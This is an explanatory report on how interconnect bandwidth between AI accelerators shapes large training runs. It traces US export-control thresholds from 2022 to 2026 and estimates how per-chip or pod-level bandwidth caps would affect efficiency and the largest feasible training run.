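# Chip interconnect bandwidth in large AI training clusters, and whether capping it limits their scale

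## The links between AI chips and the rules that cap them

Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of AI accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do the arithmetic of training. The chips work together on one job and must constantly exchange data. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which they can do so. Since 2022 the United States has at times included limits on that rate in its export controls on chips for China, and some researchers have proposed similar limits to restrain the size of training runs. Whether such a limit would constrain a cluster depends first on which links it counts.

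### Why training needs many chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text, often millions of tokens (word fragments), through the model and measure how badly it predicted each next token. They then work backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which has one number for every parameter, showing in which direction and how fast the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. Finally, the chips adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

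The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Each parameter requires about two FLOP per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so a run takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of its peak, a share that engineers call utilisation. At that rate, one H100 would need almost 3,000 years, and 16,000 of them would need about 65 days if utilisation stayed at 40%. A slow network can lower utilisation, because chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data.

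The model would not fit on one chip anyway. A common training set-up stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, for the parameter itself, its gradient and some running averages. For 400 billion parameters that is 6,400 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB, so one copy of the model fills at least 80 chips before they store any intermediate results. Chips that hold different parts of the model must pass those results to one another, and chips that process different parts of the batch must combine their gradients before any of them can start the next step.

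### The two networks of a cluster

Two networks carry this traffic. The scale-up network joins the chips inside one node (a server, typically with eight chips in the H100 generation) or, in newer designs, inside one rack. Nvidia's version is NVLink. The much slower scale-out network joins the nodes across the data center over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Nvidia's published specifications give the following speeds for each chip.

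| Link | What it joins | GB/s per direction | GB/s counted both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 | 8 chips in a node | 450 | 900 |
| InfiniBand, H100 | nodes across a data center | 50 | 100 |
| NVLink 5, Blackwell | 72 chips in a rack | 900 | 1,800 |
| NVLink 6, Rubin | 72 chips in a rack | 1,800 | 3,600 |

Such figures are easy to misread because Nvidia advertises NVLink in gigabytes per second with both directions added together, while network suppliers quote InfiniBand in gigabits per second, one way. NVLink's advertised 900 GB/s is 450 GB/s each way, and a 400-gigabit InfiniBand link carries 50 GB/s each way, since a byte is eight bits. NVLink is therefore nine times as fast as InfiniBand, not about twice as fast, as a direct comparison of 900 with 400 would imply.

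Bandwidth also differs from latency, the delay before even the smallest message arrives. The time to send a message is roughly the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth. A gigabyte of gradients takes about 2 milliseconds over the H100's NVLink and 20 over its InfiniBand link, so a latency of a few microseconds is negligible in both cases. InfiniBand moves the data in a ten-kilobyte message in 0.2 microseconds, so almost all of the sending time is latency. A cap on bandwidth therefore slows large transfers but barely affects small ones.

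The rated speed of a chip's link can also overstate the bandwidth the chip gets, because the scale-out network is a hierarchy of switches whose connections are shared. Suppose 32 chips, each with a 50 GB/s link, can together send 1,600 GB/s into one switch. If the cables from that switch to the rest of the data center carry only 400 GB/s, the network is oversubscribed four to one, and each chip gets 12.5 GB/s when all 32 send data out at once. Operators accept this to save money on switches and cables, and they try to place work so that the heaviest traffic stays between chips on the same switch.

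### October 2022: a cap with two conditions

The first US cap came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had both a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s over all inputs and outputs and a processing score of at least 4,800.

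The 600 GB/s threshold adds the two directions together and excludes traffic to volatile memory, the working memory from which the chip reads parameters and data. It also covers a chip that is "programmable to have" that rate, so slowing the links in software would not have exempted a fast chip. The processing score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. The rule uses the highest figures that the manufacturer advertises.

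The thresholds only just covered Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, which had 600 GB/s of NVLink and performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so a designer could avoid the control by lowering either number. In the A800 and H800, which it made for China, Nvidia lowered the link speed and left the arithmetic speed unchanged. A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 needed no redesign to avoid the control, because it scores above 4,800 but has no NVLink.

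### October 2023: the interconnect test goes

A year later the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect bandwidth test. In its October 2023 press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained more in the text of the new rule, where it wrote that it had learned of additional chips that could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. Analysts at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, connected the two points, noting that the Bureau had removed the very parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China.

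Without a link test, the rule needed another way to cover buyers who combine many weaker chips. Lowering the processing threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 would have covered those chips, but as CSET explains, it would also have covered old data-center chips and consumer gaming cards that the government did not want to control. So the Bureau added performance density, which is the processing score (now named total processing performance, or TPP) divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A high density indicates a modern, efficient chip that a buyer could sensibly use in large numbers.

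Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip needs a regular licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. In a lower tier, sellers must notify the government before exporting to China. This tier covers data-center chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800 and otherwise fall into the notification tier, which is how the rule came to cover the RTX 4090. The thresholds apply to a circuit board as a whole, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by putting several weak chips on one board.

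None of these tests includes link speed, so Nvidia could give its next chip for China, the H20, the same 900 GB/s of NVLink as the H100. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just outside both branches of the lower tier.

### April 2025: bandwidth returns by letter

The US government restricted H20 exports to China without publishing a new rule. NVIDIA (2025) reported that the government told it on 9 April that these exports needed a licence, and that it took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and purchase commitments. In a securities filing that month, Nvidia said the requirement also covered any other chip that achieves the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

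The thresholds became public through Intel. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* reports that Intel told its customers a chip would need a licence if it had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, at least 1,100 GB/s of input-output bandwidth, or at least 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) gives the same three numbers, but both articles rely on a single Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

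Meeting any one of the three conditions was enough to restrict a chip, which makes this test much harder to design around than the one from 2022. The limit on input-output bandwidth was fairly loose. The H20's NVLink and its ordinary connection to the host computer (128 GB/s both ways) add up to 1,028 GB/s, below the limit of 1,100 GB/s. The H20 was far over the other limits because of its memory bandwidth, about 4,000 GB/s. The combined limit was tighter, since a chip with links as fast as the H20's could have had no more than about 670 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a sixth of what the H20 has. In effect, the letters restricted fast memory and allowed fast links only on chips without it.

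Fortune (2025) reported that in late July, as part of a trade truce with China, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all.

### 2026: reported, checked and not capped

Until the Bureau published a new rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials reviewed applications to sell chips to China with a presumption of denial. They now review an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and if the exporter meets conditions on matters such as supply to US customers and security at the receiving site. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. A chip below both ceilings still needs a licence but has a better chance of getting one.

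The rule defines interconnect bandwidth as the total transfer rate, in both directions, over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, including the connection to the host computer but excluding links to other circuits in the same package. The exporter has to report this bandwidth, and an independent US laboratory has to confirm that the chip does not exceed the reported figure. But the rule does not cap it, so the exporter has no reason to reduce the NVLink speed of an H200, which is the same as that of an H100.

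The latest change, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites whose operators network them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The government therefore limits processing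 power, and uses the links between sites to decide which chips to count together.

### Which network a cap reaches

All the interconnect figures in these rules are per chip. An H100's total of 1,028 GB/s consists of 900 GB/s for NVLink and 128 GB/s for the connection to the host, which also carries its InfiniBand traffic. Removing the host connection would not bring the total below 600 GB/s, and the chip cannot work without it. A designer would therefore have to cut NVLink to about 470 GB/s, while InfiniBand could run as fast as before. A cap on a chip's total input and output thus mainly slows the scale-up network.

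The scale-out network lies largely outside such a cap, since operators build it from adapters, cables and switches that are not included in a per-chip figure. US rules do refer to the network when they define a supercomputer, which has its own export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that it meant thousands of processor cores working in one location over a fast interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, not computers connected over long distances through the internet. The definition sets a threshold for computing power within a given volume of space but not for network speed.

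To restrict the scale-out network, a rule would have to limit the traffic between pods, as some researchers have proposed. A pod is a group of chips with fast links to each other and restricted links to everything outside. A limit of 600 GB/s has a very different effect on a pod than on a single chip. If it applied to each H100, it would remove a little under half of the chip's NVLink bandwidth and none of its InfiniBand bandwidth. A 600 GB/s limit on all the traffic entering and leaving a pod of 1,000 H100s would not affect NVLink, but it would allow each chip an average of 0.6 GB/s to the outside, compared with the 100 GB/s its InfiniBand link could carry.

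## How much data each form of parallelism sends

A cap on NVLink and a cap on the network between nodes restrict different traffic, so their effects depend on what a training run sends over each. That depends on how developers divide the work. Data parallelism divides the batch of text among copies of the model, tensor parallelism divides each layer among several chips, and pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips. Expert parallelism applies only to models with many specialised sub-networks.

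Few developers publish enough about a large training run for outsiders to calculate its traffic, but Meta did for Llama 3 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained this 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s. The model has 126 layers and represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, a length called its width. (The width matches the number of chips by coincidence.) Each copy of the model occupied 128 chips, in 16 pipeline stages of eight chips each. In each training step, each of the 128 copies processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, for a total of 16.8 million tokens.

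A step takes 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million = 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each chip achieved 400 trillion FLOP per second, so all the chips together took about 6.2 seconds per step.

### All-reduce: adding up partial results

Data and tensor parallelism both leave each chip with a partial result. The chips then add up these results in an all-reduce, and each receives the total. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives the minimum traffic by counting messages.

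Suppose n chips each hold one number, every chip needs the total, and a message carries one number, which may be a running sum. Before any chip can have the total, each of the other n − 1 chips must send at least one message. After the first n − 1 messages, at most one chip can have the total, so the other n − 1 chips must each receive at least one more. The minimum is therefore 2(n − 1) messages, or 2(n − 1)/n per chip, which is 1.75 for 8 chips and 1.98 for 128.

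A two-stage method achieves this minimum. Suppose four chips each have a list of 4 million numbers. In the first stage, the reduce-scatter, each chip is assigned a different quarter of the list, receives the other three chips' versions of that quarter and adds them to its own. In the second, the all-gather, it receives the other three finished quarters. Each chip receives 3 million numbers per stage, or 6 million in total for a list of 4 million, which is 1.5 per value. Switches that do the adding themselves can roughly halve this.

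### Data parallelism

Since each copy of the model processes different text, each computes a different gradient. The copies combine their gradients in one all-reduce per step. Each chip in the Llama run held 1/128 of the model, about 3.16 billion parameters, and combined its gradients with those of the 127 chips that held the same part in other copies. With two bytes per number, each chip received:

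2 × 127/128 × 3.16 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 13 GB per step

The real total was higher, at about 19 GB. Meta added up gradients as four-byte numbers to limit rounding errors (Chu, Xie et al., *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, 2025). This doubles the traffic of the reduce-scatter but not of the all-gather, which distributes the updated parameters.

Most data-parallel transfer can overlap with computation. The backward pass produces the gradients of the last layers first, so a chip can send them while it works on earlier layers. Meta's chips had to wait only for the first all-gather and the last reduce-scatter of each step. Each all-reduce sends the same amount of data however much text a copy of the model has processed since the previous one, so a larger batch means less data-parallel traffic per token.

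### Tensor parallelism

In tensor parallelism, several chips work on the same tokens in the same layer, each with its own slice of the layer's matrices. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. At the end of each block, every chip has a partial sum for each output number. The next block needs the totals, so the chips combine their partial sums with an all-reduce. This takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes two more.

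Each copy of Llama processed 131,072 tokens per step, with 16,384 numbers per token, so each of these all-reduces covered 2.15 billion values over the step. With eight chips, each received 1.75 numbers per value, or 7.5 GB. A chip handled 126/16 = 7.9 layers on average, which gives:

4 × 7.9 × 7.5 GB ≈ 237 GB per step

Chu and colleagues describe this traffic as fully exposed, meaning the chips cannot continue until the totals arrive, so every second of sending lengthens the step. The traffic also grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a larger batch does not reduce its share of the step time.

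### Pipeline parallelism

Each pipeline stage passes its results to the next, and in the backward pass the gradients of those results travel the other way. No adding up is necessary, so the traffic is light. With 16 stages there are 15 hand-offs in each direction. At each one, the eight chips of a stage share the 2.15 billion values between them, which comes to 0.54 GB per chip. Averaged over the 16 stages, a chip receives:

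2 × 15/16 × 0.54 GB ≈ 1 GB per step

The main drawback of pipeline parallelism is idle time. If a copy's whole share of the batch went through together, only one stage would work at a time. Developers therefore split the share into m microbatches, which follow one another through the P stages. The last stage waits P − 1 turns for the first microbatch and then works for m turns, and the backward pass mirrors this. The idle fraction is (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m). With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, as in the Llama run, it would be 15/31, or 48%.

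Meta avoided most of this idle time by interleaving. Each chip held eight thin slices of the model from different depths instead of one thick slice, so each microbatch passed through the chips eight times. This reduces the idle fraction as much as multiplying m by eight would, to 15/(15 + 128), or 10.5%. Chu and colleagues report 12%, but they divide idle time by working time, for which the formula gives 15/128, or 11.7%.

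Interleaving requires more bandwidth, however. The microbatches now go through 127 hand-offs in each direction, and pipeline traffic rises from 1 GB to 8.5 GB per chip. A developer with a slow network could interleave less and accept more idle time.

A chip can send the results of one microbatch while it computes the next, provided there are enough microbatches. The 16,384-chip run had only as many microbatches as stages, and in that case Chu and colleagues count all the transfers between stages as exposed, meaning they don't overlap with computation. When Meta used 8,192 chips, each copy of the model had twice as many microbatches, the idle ratio was 5%, and utilisation was 43%, compared with 41% on 16,384 chips. Because Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens, adding chips reduced efficiency even without a bandwidth cap.

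### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips. Each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and gets the results back. Engineers call this an all-to-all exchange because any chip may have tokens for any other.

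Nvidia's report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) calculates how many numbers each chip sends in one exchange as tokens on the chip × experts per token × model width × (E − 1)/E, where E is the number of chips that share the experts. With 4,096 tokens, eight experts per token, a width of 7,168 and 64 chips, each chip sends about 0.46 GB at two bytes per number. Returning the results doubles that amount.

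Expert-parallel traffic is hard to overlap with computation because each token uses only a few experts, which leaves little arithmetic to do while the data is being sent. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token.

### The formulas side by side

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a formula for each form of parallelism, counting the numbers that all chips together receive in one step.

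| Form of parallelism | Numbers received per step, whole cluster |
|---|---|
| Data | 2N(D − 1) |
| Tensor, few chips per layer | 4Lbd(T − 1) |
| Tensor, many chips per layer | about 8Lb√(dfT) |
| Pipeline | 2bd(Pv − 1) |
| Expert | 2bd(L − 1)(E − 1)/E |

N is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of blocks, d the model's width and f the larger width inside the feed-forward block. D is the number of copies of the model, T the number of chips that share a layer, P the number of pipeline stages, v the number of slices per chip in an interleaved pipeline, and E the number of groups the experts are divided into. Multiplying a result by the bytes per number and dividing by the number of chips gives the average traffic per chip.

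For Llama, L is 252 in the tensor formula because Llama runs attention and feed-forward one after the other and needs an all-reduce for each, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat them as a single block. With this value, the formula for few chips again gives 237 GB per chip. The formula for many chips applies when it is worth cutting the matrices along both dimensions.

The formula for expert parallelism assumes that each token goes to one expert per layer and then directly to the next layer. Nvidia's count has each token go to eight experts and return from each, which makes the traffic about 16 times as large.

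### Why tensor parallelism stays on NVLink

The table below shows how long the Llama traffic in one 6.2-second step would take at the rated speed of each of the H100's two links.

| Traffic | GB received per chip | Over NVLink (450 GB/s) | Over the scale-out network (50 GB/s) | Overlap in Meta's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 237 | 0.5 s | 4.7 s | none |
| Data | 19 | 0.04 s | 0.4 s | nearly all |
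| Pipeline | 8.5 | 0.02 s | 0.2 s | little or none |

Moving the tensor traffic from NVLink to the scale-out network would add more than 4 seconds to each step, because the chips cannot compute while they wait for it. This is true even though the traffic averages only 38 GB/s over the whole step, which is below the capacity of a 50 GB/s link. The data and pipeline traffic together take less than 0.6 seconds on the slower network, and most of that overlaps with computation.

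Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism within the eight-chip node and ran pipeline and data parallelism across its Ethernet network. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes the same arrangement as general practice.

Meta needed tensor parallelism. Its batch contained 2,048 sequences, so with 16,384 chips at least eight had to work on each sequence, and a larger group would not have fit in one node. Using less tensor parallelism is faster where possible. In trials on about 2,000 chips, Chu and colleagues gained roughly 10% in speed by splitting each layer over four chips instead of eight, though this takes more memory per chip.

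Fully sharded data parallelism is an alternative to pipeline parallelism. Each chip stores only a fraction of the parameters and fetches the rest from other chips as it reaches each layer. Chu and colleagues calculated that with this method, the Llama run would have done about 8,000 FLOP per byte fetched. An H100 at peak speed can do nearly 20,000 FLOP in the time its network link takes to deliver a byte, so the chips would have had to wait for parameters.

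### Few pairs of chips need fast links

This layout leaves most of the cluster's possible connections unused. A chip in the Llama run exchanges tensor traffic with the seven others in its node and pipeline traffic with one chip in the stage before and one in the stage after. If the 128 copies combine their gradients in a ring, with each chip passing sums to the next, each chip has two more partners. It then communicates with 11 of the 16,383 other chips, or 0.07%.

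In *Rail-only*, Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern when they calculated the traffic of GPT-style models with 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 3,072 A100s. More than 99% of chip pairs exchanged no data, and tensor parallelism accounted for over 75% of all data sent. Traffic between nodes always went between chips in the same position, such as from the first chip in one node to the first chip in another.

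Operators often connect the chips in the same position in each server to the same switches, forming a "rail". They then join the rails through another layer of switches, the spine. Wang and colleagues proposed leaving out the spine. They estimate that this would cut the network's cost by 38% to 77% without slowing the training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Mixture-of-experts models send data between rails. This data can go first over NVLink to the chip in the same node that is on the destination's rail, then along that rail. On H100 nodes this slows the all-to-all exchange by about 11%, roughly the ratio of the rail's link speed to NVLink's.

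These results come from a mathematical model, not from a cluster built this way. In *RailX*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025) object that such designs do not account for the latest workloads, especially expert parallelism. That is only partly fair, since Wang and colleagues did include a mixture-of-experts model. But it was modest, adding 128 experts per expert layer to a base model of 1.3 billion parameters, and they considered it on only 128 chips. The finding is easier to trust for dense models, because it follows directly from the layout. A rule that only stopped operators from linking every chip to every other at full speed would hardly slow the training of a dense model.

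### Why an oversubscribed top layer was enough

Meta's cluster had eight pods of 3,072 H100s, with full bandwidth inside each pod but a top layer of switches oversubscribed seven to one. If all chips sent data to other pods at once, each would get about 7 GB/s. But a copy of Llama needs only 128 chips, so 24 copies fit in a pod. All the tensor and pipeline traffic can therefore stay inside the pod, and only the gradients and updated parameters have to travel between pods.

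Patel and Nishball describe a procedure that can reduce even this traffic. Each pod first adds up its own gradients, leaving each chip with the pod's totals for a small share of the parameters. The pods then exchange only these totals, and each pod distributes the results internally. With 24 copies per pod, each chip handles 3.16 billion/24 = 132 million parameters. At four bytes per gradient and two per updated parameter, it receives at most 0.8 GB from outside the pod. This takes about 0.1 seconds at 7 GB/s, whereas the tensor traffic for the same layer would take 33 seconds.

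A whole pod's traffic is at most 405 billion × 6 bytes, or about 2,400 GB, per step in each direction. This total depends on the model's size, not the number of chips in the pod, so a larger pod needs less outside bandwidth per chip.

Patel and Nishball report that no operator of a large cluster pays for full bandwidth across the whole cluster, because that would take four layers of switches and a lot of expensive optical equipment. One major firm connects its InfiniBand islands over the ordinary Ethernet network it also uses to load data. A cap on traffic between large pods would therefore slow a run like Llama's only if it were far below the combined speed of the chips' own links.

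### Mixture-of-experts models and 72-chip racks

In mixture-of-experts models, the heaviest traffic is instead the all-to-all exchange between experts, so developers keep it on NVLink. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 512 Nvidia B200s, in nodes of eight, that used no tensor parallelism. The developers spread the experts over the eight chips of each node, which kept the exchange on NVLink, and otherwise used eight pipeline stages and data parallelism. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a run that also kept expert parallelism within the node, together with tensor parallelism, but used fully sharded data parallelism between nodes and no pipeline.

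Expert parallelism sometimes needs more than the eight chips in a node. When Nvidia's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s, they spread its experts over 64 chips, or eight nodes. With standard software, the all-to-all exchange would have taken nearly half of each step, so they used faster routines and overlapped the exchange with computation, which required extra memory.

On GB200 systems, where NVLink joins the 72 chips of a rack, the same 64-way split fits inside one rack. The engineers no longer needed to overlap the exchange with computation, and the main bottleneck became the host processors that issue work to the chips. They also dropped tensor parallelism and cut the number of pipeline stages from eight to four, mainly because each chip has more memory. Speed per chip rose from 368 to 1,048 trillion FLOP per second, but much of that gain comes from the faster chips rather than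 the network.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because the hardware stayed the same. During reinforcement learning, the software had been splitting some expert groups across racks, so their traffic had to use InfiniBand. Keeping each group within a single rack raised overall throughput by 20%.

As NVLink joins more chips, training also depends more on NVLink and less on the scale-out network between racks. A per-chip cap, which slows NVLink, would therefore do more damage, and a cap on the scale-out network would do less. In the model of Wang and colleagues, quadrupling the speed of the scale-out network from 12.5 to 50 GB/s improved the step time of a trillion-parameter dense model by 36% when NVLink joined 8 chips, but by only 8% when it joined 256. Quadrupling the speed of NVLink improved the step time by 8% with 8 chips and 13% with 256.

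## What a cap costs in efficiency and cluster size

### The Llama run on slower links

The traffic figures for Llama 3 405B give a first estimate of how much slower links would reduce training efficiency. In each 6.2-second step, the chips waited about 0.5 seconds for 237 GB of tensor-parallel traffic to cross NVLink at 450 GB/s. At 200 GB/s, the H800's link speed, the same traffic would take 1.2 seconds. The step would last 11% longer, and utilisation would drop from 41% to 37%.

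Links seldom reach their rated speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the H800's achievable speed at about 160 GB/s. If the H100's NVLink falls short of its rating by the same proportion, the H800's slower links would lengthen the step by 13%.

A much stricter cap could force the tensor traffic onto links of 50 GB/s, the speed of the scale-out network. The transfers would then take 4.7 seconds, the step would last 68% longer, and utilisation would drop to 24%.

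These estimates assume that Meta kept the same layout and could not overlap any of the extra transfer time with computation, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller. To finish on the same day, Meta would have needed 11% or 68% more chips if the larger cluster ran as efficiently. But utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows, and slower links make it fall sooner.

### The smallest efficient piece of work

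The more chips share a training run, the less work each one gets, and below a certain amount a chip spends longer exchanging data than computing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this effect mathematically in 2024.

Suppose a chip holds a square piece, d' numbers on a side, of each of the two matrices in a block, and processes b' tokens at a time. The forward and backward passes together take 6d'²b' multiply-accumulates, where one multiply-accumulate is a multiplication and an addition, or two FLOP. The chip also takes part in four all-reduces, in which it receives about 8d'b' numbers. If it performs C multiply-accumulates per second and receives B numbers per second, computing and receiving take equally long when:

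6d'²b' / C = 8d'b' / B, which gives d' = 4C / (3B)

The arithmetic grows with the square of d', but the traffic grows only in proportion to d'. A chip can therefore overlap its traffic with computation only if its piece is large enough; otherwise it has to wait. Halving B doubles the smallest efficient d' and quadruples the area of the piece, so only a quarter as many chips can efficiently share each matrix.

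Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply the formula to whole nodes, because the links between nodes are the tightest constraint. A node of eight H100s performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second and receives 2 × 10¹¹ two-byte numbers per second over InfiniBand, so d' is about 26,400.

The smallest efficient piece limits how many nodes can work on a run, and therefore how large a run they can finish in a given time. For a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best use of a fixed amount of computing, the limit in multiply-accumulates is:

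T = (1/960) × [(b/L) × C × t / (d'²b')]²

Here b is the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of blocks and t the training time. The chips' memory speed sets the smallest efficient b', which is about 590 tokens for an H100 node. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and three months of training, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of that size would occupy roughly 300,000 nodes, or 2.5 million H100s, running at full speed. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same work, gives the corresponding model's size as around 15 trillion parameters.

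### Halving the bandwidth between nodes

In this formula the limit scales with the fourth power of B, because d' is squared inside a bracket that is itself squared. Halving the bandwidth between nodes therefore lowers the limit 16-fold, from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also ran a fuller simulation, which searches for the fastest way to divide the work and accounts for delays and memory speed at several levels of the chip. They define the limit as the run size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain, so a developer can exceed it by accepting some loss of efficiency. For H100 nodes the simulation also gives a limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but faster links raise this limit much less.

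| Hardware simulated | Limit, dense model (FLOP) | Limit, mixture-of-experts model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 nodes with InfiniBand | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Same, all latencies a tenth as long | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

By the fourth-power rule, NVLink's ninefold speed advantage would raise the limit more than 6,000-fold. In the simulation, the limit rises only 20-fold for dense models, because other delays slow the chips once the links are fast enough. Raising the limit more than a thousandfold requires both faster links and shorter delays.

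A cap would reduce bandwidth, and the fourth-power rule may be a better guide to a reduction than to an increase, because bandwidth matters more relative to the other constraints as links get slower. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not simulate a reduction, so the 16-fold figure is best read as a rough estimate.

In the simulation, the limit is slightly lower for the H100 than for the older A100, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP against 3 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the H100's link and memory speeds, which did not keep up with its faster arithmetic. A cap that stayed fixed while chips improved would widen the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth with each generation.

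Larger NVLink groups, by contrast, raise the limit. If NVLink joined 72 chips instead of 8 and each chip's speeds stayed the same, C in the formula would grow ninefold while d' and b' would not change, so the limit would rise 81-fold. This estimate is too high, since even NVLink between all chips gives only a 20-fold gain in the simulation. Still, limits calculated for eight-chip nodes probably understate what clusters of 72-chip racks can do.

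### More chips can make up for bandwidth but not latency

A developer who exceeds the efficient limit can still train faster by adding chips, but each additional chip contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation falls roughly as N^(−1/3) or N^(−1/4), where N is the number of chips and the exponent depends on how many ways the developer divides the work. Total speed is proportional to N times utilisation, so it grows as N^(2/3) or N^(3/4). To make up for a cap that doubles the training time, a developer would need about 2.8 times as many chips in the first case (2^(3/2)) or 2.5 times as many in the second (2^(4/3)).

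| Effect of the cap on training time | Chips needed if utilisation holds | If it falls as N^(−1/4) | If it falls as N^(−1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% longer | 1.11 times | 1.14 times | 1.16 times |
| 68% longer | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Twice as long | 2 times | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Ten times as long | 10 times | 22 times | 32 times |

The first two rows use the Llama estimates. Under a cap like the H800's, a developer would need about a seventh more chips, and correspondingly more electricity and building space. A developer who can get enough chips could still complete a run despite the tenfold slowdown in the last row, although the cost may well be prohibitive.

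Latency is different because a training run contains steps that chips cannot do at the same time. Each block has to wait for the one before it, and each update of the parameters has to wait for the previous update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, covering both the delay within the chip and the delay of the network. With two multiplications per block in each direction and 100 blocks, a training step takes at least:

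4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model a developer could train in that time would have about 440 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding more chips would not help, because utilisation would fall in proportion to 1/N and total speed would stay the same.

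Llama's 6.2-second steps were more than a thousand times longer than this minimum, so current runs are far from the latency limit. A bandwidth cap would not lower that limit, but a device that delayed every message would. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the latency, so a tenfold increase in latency would lower it 100-fold.

### Batch size and depth

Both limits depend on the square of b/L, where b is the batch size and L is the number of blocks, and neither is easy to predict for future models. A larger batch gives developers more work to divide among chips. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, additional tokens barely improve the gradient, so the extra computing is largely wasted.

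In their baseline, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found growth closer to the cube root in its own models. Using DeepSeek's estimate raises the simulated limit for H100s from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Epoch AI tried a third estimate, from another 2024 paper, and got about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Changing this assumption therefore moves the limit by two to five orders of magnitude, far more than halving the bandwidth does.

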